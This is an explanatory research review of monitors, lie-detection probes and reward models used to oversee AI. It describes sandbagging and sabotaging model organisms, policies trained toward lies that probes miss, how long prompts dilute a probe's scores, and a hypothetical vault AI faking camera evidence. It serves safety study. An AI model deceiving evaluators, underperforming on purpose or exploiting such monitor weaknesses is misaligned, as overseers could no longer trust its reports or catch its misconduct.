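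The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the secret instructions affected the activations it read, while the language model was not shown those instructions. But detecting the instructions would not have been enough to classify every step correctly, because the harmless steps in the test included those that an agent took before it began its side task. The number of steps of each kind implies that a probe that detected only the instructions would score between 0.81 and 0.85 on the three largest agents.

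The FAR.AI researchers also tested their most complex probe on seven of the UK researchers' model organisms. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. This is a large improvement in detecting lies that come from training, although the test again used lies that the model had acknowledged in its chain of thought.

The new probe's design also contributed to the improvement, and may have mattered more than the varied training data. It reads six layers and every word of the last exchange, while the older probe reads a single layer at a single word. Simple one-layer probes trained on the new data had a median AUROC between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Differences other than the design, including the training data, therefore account for at most 0.11 of the improvement. A much simpler method did about as well as the complex probe in a version of the test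 with the chain of thought removed. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the complex probe.

To separate the effects of variety and quantity, the researchers trained 640 probes on different numbers of transcripts from different numbers of scenario families, and tested them on agent sabotage. With 6,000 transcripts, using more than one family sometimes raised AUROC by a few hundredths. With 39,000, using 28 families instead of 14 changed it by at most 0.005. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised average AUROC for every probe on each of the three largest models, usually by less than 0.03. Quantity therefore mattered more than the number of families. Variety may still help, since every family already contains many subjects and phrasings, and most share the follow-up design that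 removes easy proxies.

The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms at mathematics, with an AUROC of only 0.63 when the chain of thought was removed. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier example of the model giving a deliberately bad answer. The researchers suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe that it underperforms, in which case its denial is not a lie. A separate method of reading the activations also did worst on this organism, which supports their view, but its higher AUROC of 0.80 suggests that the probe missed some of the available information. Such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise a researcher could explain any missed lie by saying that the model believed it.

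### When real examples are scarce

A developer may have millions of harmless conversations but only a few confirmed cases of serious misconduct. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the harmless ones can make up for the shortage. They trained probes with one to ten positive examples and either the same number of negative examples or far more.

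For spam emails, using 1,750 negative examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 across the five best probes. For dishonest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 340 negative examples raised it by 0.055. Having a language model write one extra positive example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Writing 10 or 20 per real example made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

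These results mostly concern new cases from the same source as the training data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a strict threshold by about three percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, both measures fell slightly. Many harmless examples can therefore help a monitor recognise a rare kind of misconduct, but they do not show what other kinds look like.

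### A harmful request in a long prompt

A monitor can also fail on a familiar kind of misconduct if the input has an unfamiliar form. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then placed harmful requests about cyberattacks before, after or between large collections of ordinary code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones.

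A linear probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because it averages its scores over the whole text. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 200-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens has an average of (500 − 150)/200 = 1.75, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe does not flag it.

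Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose the probe scores every stretch of ten tokens, and each harmless stretch has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. If these chances are independent, about 0.02% of harmless 200-token prompts cause a false alarm, compared with 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. Both problems appear in the measured results. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in its average.

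| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe using the highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
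| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The probe that used the highest ten-token average worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

All but one of the probes in the table were trained with the same limit on prompt length, and they did about equally well on short attacks. Their results on long prompts differed greatly, mainly because of how they combined the scores of individual tokens, which is part of a probe's inductive bias. The random seed mattered much less. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and measured an overall error that gives most weight to false alarms. Choosing the best run on validation data typically lowered this error by 0.003, while replacing the linear probe with the best design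 lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

Generalising to longer prompts is easier than generalising to a new kind of lie, because the developers knew that users would send long prompts and could label examples to test on. Even so, no monitor design was best on every test set, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that monitors need varied training data as well as a suitable design to generalise broadly.

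## When people cannot label the hard cases, which rule does the judge learn?

The developers of the Gemini probes could fix the failure on long prompts because people can recognise a request for a cyberattack in a prompt of any length. That fix isn't available when people can't tell what the right label is. For example, developers may want a monitor that checks whether statements are true to learn the rule "approve if true". But because the labels come from people, the rule "approve if a person would believe it" fits the labels at least as well.

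| Statement | Approve if true | Approve if believed | Label people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | good | good | good |
| Obvious falsehood | bad | bad | bad |
| Persuasive falsehood | bad | good | good |
| Truth that seems false | good | bad | bad |

In the earlier example of truth and length, one short true answer, labelled good, ruled out "approve if long". No label from these people can rule out the belief rule, because the rules agree on the first two kinds of statement and the human label matches the belief rule on the other two.

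The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are systematic or random. Suppose people mislabel 1% of 5,000 statements because the falsehoods were persuasive. A learner that looks for the shortest full description of the labels could use the truth rule plus a list of the 50 exceptions, which takes about 400 bits. The belief rule needs no list, so the learner will choose it unless it takes over 400 bits more to describe than the truth rule. With 500,000 labels the list takes about 40,000 bits, so extra data favours the wrong rule. If the 1% were random slips instead, neither rule could predict them, so both would need the same list and the slips would favour neither.

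### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

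The predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it could not predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, a monitor similar to a probe, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't be sure.

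Two different reporters would get a perfect score in training. The "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. After a theft that people can't detect from the video, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, but the simulator would report that it is still there. Adding cameras would help only until the system found actions that made the diamond appear safe on all of them.

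### Why penalties may favour the wrong reporter

Developers could try to break the tie by adding a penalty that makes the human simulator score worse in training. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and, for each one, look for a situation in which it could fail.

One is a penalty on complexity, but this can select the simulator when the predictor's concepts are far from ours. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. That dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. If the predictor represents rooms and diamonds, the translator might take one million bits, and the penalty would select it. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator might take 100 million, and the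 penalty would select the simulator.

A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. It is meant to favour the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, over the simulator, which reasons through the evidence afresh. But in an enormous predictor even a lookup may involve many internal variables, and the human reasoning needed for the training questions may be easy, so the penalty may favour the simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because a dataset with hard enough reasoning problems might give the translator a lasting advantage.

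"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for reading the later stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator needs only the earlier steps that settle where the diamond is. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either fact is settled can stop reading earlier than an honest one, and so receives a smaller penalty.

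The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Unlike the simulator, the translator can give different answers about two situations that look identical on camera. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

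These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but they don't show that it would fail in a real network. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, which is a far stricter requirement than usually working. Even so, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

### What is provable about the two rules

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model gives it the highest probability of being correct. A model is robustly capable if it gets the highest expected reward in every situation within a stated range. The evaluator rewards whichever answer it thinks is most likely to be correct.

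According to their first theorem, if evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern that the model can learn, every robustly capable model is dishonest and gives the answer the evaluator would give. As with the list of exceptions, the reason is that copying the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some cases outside it. If the training method does not favour any one of the models that do equally well in training, it may produce a model that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

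The first theorem assumes that training finds the best model for the reward, which finite training does not guarantee. The second assumes that training is indifferent between rules that fit the same data, but real training methods strongly favour some of them. The second theorem therefore adds little to the counting result for perfect labels, which is that honesty needs a suitable inductive bias. The first is more worrying, because with enough systematic mistakes even a bias towards honesty will reduce the model's reward.

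### Separating values from mistakes

A reward model has a related problem when a labeller chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, because the labeller may value confidence, or may value truth and have made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot distinguish these explanations by preferring the simpler one.

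They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split it into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into actions and includes all the person's errors. The only requirement is that

p(R) = π.

Three absurd pairs always meet it:

- The person values nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.
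- The person values exactly what they do. R gives 1 to the action they take in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the planner always picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person values the opposite of what they do. R gives −1 to the action they take and 0 to the others, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three absurd pairs is π with a few short instructions, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic pair also has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that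 this makes the realistic pair more complex than the absurd ones, but leave this as a conjecture.

A fourth pair is harder to dismiss. Take the realistic pair, reverse the sign of every reward, and use a planner −p that reverses the sign again before it plans:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Describing the exact opposite of a person's values takes only a few more bits than describing the values themselves, so simplicity can't separate the two. Like other results about program length, this one assumes a programming language with short instructions for operations such as "reverse the sign".

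Developers of reward models rule out the reversed pair by assuming a planner, which is a rule for how people's values lead to their choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as σ(r(A) − r(B)). This implies that people mostly choose what they value and sometimes slip. If developers assumed that people mostly choose what they dislike, the formula would be σ(r(B) − r(A)), and scores with the opposite sign would fit the same choices equally well. The usual assumption is much more sensible, but it treats every systematic mistake as a preference. If labellers keep choosing confident wrong answers, training raises the score for confidence.

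People judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes would not replace those assumptions, because the answers vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The theorem shows that a bias towards simplicity is not sufficient, but it does not rule out richer biases.

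### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One such assumption is a model of what people believed when they gave their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person values an output by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The person's score uses the features they believe are present, while the true value uses the features that are really there:

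score given = sum of (believed amount × weight)

true value = sum of (real amount × weight).

If developers know what the person believed, they can work backwards from the scores to the weights. In an example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator reviews four blocks of code. The table lists the features the evaluator believes each block has, with invented scores in the last column.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
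|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block D's score implies that validity has a weight of 3, so simplicity must have a weight of 1 and syntax errors a weight of −2. Block D has a security vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Since the evaluator never believed that any block was vulnerable, the scores are compatible with any weight for vulnerability, including a positive one.

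A further block, E, has the same real features as D, but the evaluator notices its vulnerability and gives it −2. The weight for vulnerability is therefore −2 − 3 = −5. The developers can then correct D's score from 3 to −2, although the evaluator never noticed the vulnerability in D. Without the belief model, D and E would look like identical blocks with contradictory scores, and a least-squares fit would give vulnerability a weight of −2.5, half the right penalty.

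Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of every output if each possible output's real features are a weighted combination of the evaluator's beliefs about features that appear in the feedback. In practice, this means the evaluator must notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. The method can therefore correct for flaws that people often miss, but not for flaws that nobody could ever recognise, unless developers know something else about the weights.

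The harder condition to meet is that developers must know the belief model, which includes the real features as well as the believed ones. In the vault, they would already have to know about the picture in front of the camera. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a broader model instead, if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using a capable language model's activations as the real features, and the same model's activations when prompted to think like a typical evaluator as the believed features. Developers would fit a linear reward to the believed features and apply it to the real ones. Lang and Forré call simulating human beliefs the most speculative part of the plan, and they have not tested it. A prompt can change what a model writes without making its activations resemble a person's beliefs.

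### Reward models that learn a related trait

Experiments can test part of this problem by training a model on cases where two traits coincide, then testing it on cases where they differ. Clymer, Baker and colleagues did this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023), using reward models built on Llama models of up to 30 billion parameters. Across 69 pairs of instruction sets, they trained on one set and tested on the other to see whether the reward models had learned to judge how well a response follows an instruction.

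Reward models scored very well on many tests outside their training data. One trained only on Python programming was right on 84% of questions on American history. But its success did not come from a general ability to judge whether a response follows instructions. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, reward models still tended to prefer the right one. They also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey, and they favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

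Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a baseline that picked whichever response was more predictable to the original language model. The largest reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test examples and with the correct label on only 66%, so it behaved slightly more like a detector of ordinary internet text than a judge of instruction-following. The reason is unclear. Predictable responses may usually have been the right ones in training, but the baseline's accuracy on the training data barely predicted how often a reward model later made the same mistakes as the baseline. There was also only weak evidence for a second explanation, that traits common in pretraining text, such as helpfulness, are easier to learn.

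Larger models generalised better to new subjects and formats, but on average they did no better than smaller ones on the tests designed to separate instruction-following from related traits. Methods that used the models' activations more directly helped somewhat. On 15 of the hardest combinations, the best of these methods improved on the baseline by 12% of what the model was capable of. Ordinary fine-tuning improved on it by 4%, and the largest possible improvement was 48%. The best method still scored close to chance or below it on six of the 15.

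The labels in these experiments were mostly correct. A student checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels. The tests therefore show what reward models learn from good labels that fit two traits, but provide little evidence about training on labels with systematic mistakes.

In some of the tests, reward models were trained on easy cases and tested on hard ones, as developers would have to do if people could label only the easy ones. Clymer and colleagues counted a task as harder if fewer English speakers could evaluate it. After training on easy visual puzzles, the largest reward model judged about 75% of much harder ones correctly. Reward models generalised less well on programming problems and general instructions, and both tests were among the 15 hardest combinations. Another of the 15 trained models on pairs of poor responses and then asked them to pick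 the better of two good ones. People could check all the answers, so a model that had learned to predict what people believe would also have passed the easy-to-hard tests.

In a more direct test, described in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes only on prompts without "Bob", where the models' answers were right. On prompts with "Bob", the probes could still recover the right answer from the activations, as a direct translator would. This shows that a probe can find the truth in a model that outputs something else. But the probes' training data contained only correct labels and no "Bob" prompts, so the probes had no opportunity to learn the errors.

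### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did train on systematically wrong labels. They wanted to know what will happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

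gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst when trained as reward models on ChatGPT preference data, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If a teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 75%,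 a student that recovered 10% of the gap would score 61.5%.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A student's rate of agreement with its teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 10% of cases. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. This fits the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues, since longer training brings the student closer to the rule that best predicts the labels.

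One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another remedy was to train a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher. This helped with chess, made little difference to the language questions, and did not help reward models.

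Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human supervisors. A large model may have no ready-made representation of a small model's errors, which makes them hard to copy. But it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human errors easy to predict. In Burns and colleagues' preliminary tests with artificial teachers, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The experiments also used tasks that people can do, so the pretraining text probably contained many examples of good performance. The errors in the labels were systematic, as they would be with human supervisors, but they may have been unusually easy to overcome.

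Later theory partly supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limitations come from the teacher's quality and the training objective. It recommends stopping before the student fits the teacher's labels too closely. For tasks with numerical answers, it also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Disagreement is a good sign only when those assumptions hold, because a student can also disagree by making new mistakes.

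Two proposals try to separate the evaluator's view from the model's own. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, gives it information about each one's quality, and then asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would want. No ideal evaluator took part in training, so the rule "satisfy the best evaluator seen so far" fits the training data as well as the intended rule does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses one phrasing for facts and another for what people say, so that a user can ask about the fact itself. The paper describes this as a partial answer because it reaches only the knowledge that a model can put into words.

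### Sending doubtful answers to better labellers

If some people can recognise the hard cases but charge too much to check everything, developers can use a monitor to decide which responses these experts see. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using the method from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. A linear probe scores each response for signs of deception. Suspicious responses go to an expensive labeller who reliably prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one whom a plausible lie can fool. Their preferences are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. The cheap labeller's errors are systematic because they favour persuasive lies.

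The method worked better with larger models, even though a more capable reward model can learn more precisely what the cheap labeller misses. With a probe set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend at strict settings. The probes improved with model size because larger models' activations separated lies from honest answers more cleanly.

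A rate of 14% is still high for a probe that caught 99% of lies on the training data. At that detection rate, only 1% of responses would have escaped the probe even if every response had been a lie. Training must therefore have moved the largest policy towards lies that the probe missed, much as a policy exploits the errors of a reward model.

The method also required experts to check many more honest responses when the probe and the policy were trained on different datasets. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same dataset as the policy flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. For every 10,000 honest Qwen responses, the experts would have to check at least 4,300 instead of 190. Training the probe on another model's writing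 had a similar effect. When it then judged the policy's own writing at strict settings, it flagged more than half of the honest responses from an eight-billion-parameter model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged response without asking an expert. This worked almost as well when false alarms were rare. In both versions, though, training the probe required someone who could identify lies. Every lie in the main dataset was recognisable from the conversation, so the experiment only covers labellers who could have found the truth but missed it.

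### Judging research proposals

AI safety research is itself hard for people to evaluate, and AI systems now do some of it. Anthropic, for example, asked Claude to find better ways for weak models to teach stronger ones. To direct such research, models need to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the final labels 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

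With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. It is also 17 points below the estimate for human experts.

The models in TASTE judged the proposals without first training on easier pairs, so TASTE does not test generalisation from easy labels to hard ones. The discussion and the confidence filter were meant to reduce noise in the labels, but they can't remove a mistake that experienced researchers share. A model that avoided the mistake would be marked wrong. A perfect score would show that a model can predict what experts prefer, which a human simulator can also do.

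## Can developers choose the bias instead of inheriting it?

Developers can replace parts of a judge's inductive bias, but each replacement adds its own assumptions. They can collect examples that rule out a proxy rule, penalise the judge for using a particular feature, give it written instructions, or have people decide how the training examples should extend to new cases. Each approach requires someone to supply knowledge that the original labels do not contain.

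### Examples that separate the intended rule from a proxy

In the example of truth and length, one short true answer, labelled good, ruled out "approve if long". Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to work out which examples a reward model needs in general. A doctor sees how a patient fared on one drug and wants to know how the same patient would have fared on another. Similarly, a developer sees which of two responses a labeller chose and wants to know what that person would have chosen from a pair they never saw.

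The recorded choices are enough to answer this question if

- each label is the choice that the labeller really would make for that pair,
- nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs a labeller sees and which responses that labeller prefers,
- a limited set of features, such as length, tone and accuracy, accounts for everything in a text that influences the choice, and
- every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the training data.

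Under these conditions, a developer can predict the choice for a new pair from the average choice on training pairs with the same features. The truth-and-length training set fails the last condition because it contains no short true answers. Ordinary data usually comes closer to meeting it, but some combinations of features are rare. For instance, complete answers tend to be long, so few are both complete and concise.

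Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of rare combinations on UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the correct preference by the formula

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and trained reward models on the resulting choices without showing them the scores. Suppose answer A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for following instructions, while answer B scores 2 and 4. B should win by 3.5 to 2.75, but a judge that gave the two qualities equal weight would choose A. If truthful answers nearly always follow instructions too, the training data contains few pairs like this, so it provides little evidence about the weights.

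As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same source fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs from a source where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. This is a realistic problem, since the correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63. Enough data would solve it, because every combination of the two qualities appeared in training, but a strong correlation greatly increases the amount required.

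The condition about unrecorded influences often fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices can't learn whether jargon suits the question or the person. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset with two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, and specified which standard each reward model should apply. In the extreme case, all the helpfulness labels were for ordinary requests and all the harmlessness labels were for prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Three designs of reward model then scored just below 55% when applying either standard to the other kind of prompt. Adding mismatched examples to the training data improved all three.

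One of the designs also trained the network to hide which standard a labeller had used, which further improved accuracy when mismatched examples were rare. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the network helps only to a limited extent. They want developers to vary the features of responses deliberately instead of relying on whatever conversations users happen to have.

Even data that meets all four conditions would only teach a reward model to predict what labellers choose, including their systematic mistakes.

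Developers can vary features deliberately by making pairs of responses that differ only in what decides the preference. In *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares a rejected response with its own answer, explains what is wrong, and corrects the response with as few changes as possible. For example, a user asks how to get the last item of a Python list called L. The rejected response uses L[0], which gives the first item. The corrected response uses L[-1] and is otherwise identical.

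A training step for an explicit reward model depends on the difference between the activations for the two responses, so features the responses share largely cancel out. The Python pair therefore teaches the judge almost nothing about length or format, and does little to remove an existing preference for long responses. Removing that preference requires pairs in which the longer response is worse.

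Zhou and colleagues tested their method on RM-Bench, a benchmark with a hard part where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. An ordinary three-billion-parameter reward model scored 13.6% on this part, where guessing would score 50%, so it usually chose the more elaborate response. The new method raised the score to 32.2%. The method also changes the loss and keeps training the model to write text, so the edited pairs may account for only part of the gain. A second experiment started from preference data that already had labels. In that experiment, the method did not improve accuracy on the hard part (42.0%, against 43.2% for ordinary training), although accuracy on RewardBench rose by about ten points.

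The language model that edits the responses also determines which differences matter, so the reward model may inherit its mistakes. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post about how AI systems learn values, illustrates the same decision with a network that recognises forks. Developers should vary both the features that make something a fork, such as the number of tines, and those that do not, such as the lighting. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognising one with four, but a fork with six is outside the training range on a feature that matters. For a lie detector, the corresponding variations are new kinds of lie, which remain difficult, and new writing styles, which are easier to cover. The post accepts that broader training data would not solve alignment alone.

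### Penalties for using a chosen feature

A developer who already suspects a proxy can change the training objective instead of the data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise a reward model when its activations reveal a feature that the developers consider irrelevant. They measure this with mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. It is zero when knowing one gives no help at all. Their goal is to maximise

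I(predicted preference; responses) − λ I(predicted preference; b),

where b is the unwanted feature and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly in a large network, so Li and colleagues approximate both terms. They use the ordinary pairwise loss for the first term. For the second, they add a small classifier that predicts b from the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. When the unwanted feature is length, b records whether the preferred response is the longer one. The penalty is the classifier's average log probability for the true values of b, minus its average log probability for values taken from other pairs in the same batch.

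Suppose the preferred response is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier always gives the true value a probability of 0.9. Its average log probability for the true values is log 0.9, or −0.11. Values from other pairs match the true one only half the time, so the average for those is

(log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.20.

The penalty is the difference, about 1.10. If the activations contained no information about length, the classifier could do no better than 0.5 in either case, and the penalty would be zero. The reward model computes its score from these activations, so the score can't contain more information about length than they do. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier's task harder.

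Earlier methods penalised the correlation between reward and length, which captures only straight-line relationships. If a reward model favoured medium-length responses, its reward could have zero correlation with length but would still have positive mutual information with it. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues reduced length to "longer" or "shorter", so a preference for medium length could still go unpenalised.

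The method worked best on formatting. The researchers added pairs of responses that were identical except for bold text or a list format, and marked the formatted version as better. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, yet an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The penalty reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the misleading pairs also brought them close to 50%, but the resulting reward model did worse on RewardBench.

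Length bias was harder to reduce. The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was still the lowest of the methods compared. The preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the labels did not simply favour length. The difficulty is probably partly that length often correlates with quality, while the added bold text was unrelated to it. A policy trained with the new reward model averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, against 62.8% for the baseline, but about three-quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test.

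Li and colleagues also inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into responses in 40% of the training pairs, usually the preferred ones. They then tested reward models on pairs in which only the worse response had the phrase. The penalty raised accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%. When they penalised length at the same time, accuracy was 84.4%, so the two penalties partly interfered with each other. The experiment tested only one stock phrase, and a policy could flatter users in many other ways.

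*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) presents PRISM, a method that penalises several features at once. Simple programs measure response length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The training objective penalises any correlation between these measurements and the reward. It also raises the target gap between two responses' scores by up to 0.1 when their measurements are similar, so that the reward model has to find some other difference between them.

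A PRISM reward model with eight billion parameters scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it scored only 46.9% on the hard part, where it preferred the more elaborate wrong response to the right one slightly more than half the time. Style can therefore decide individual comparisons even when its correlation with reward is near zero across the whole dataset.

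Both methods depend on someone to choose the unwanted features. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM benefits from prior knowledge of specific shortcuts. The features it extracts include creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model whose scores were unrelated to helpfulness would be useless for most purposes. Even length is sometimes relevant, because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the best length for a summary differs from the best length for creative writing.

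Li and colleagues use "inductive bias" for an unwanted pattern in the data, such as a link between length and preference. In Mitchell's sense, their penalty is also an inductive bias, because it makes the learner choose one rule over another that fits the same labels. The penalty replaces one bias with another. A learner with no inductive bias could not generalise at all. In the truth-and-length example, a developer could penalise length or truth, and the labels give no reason to prefer either.

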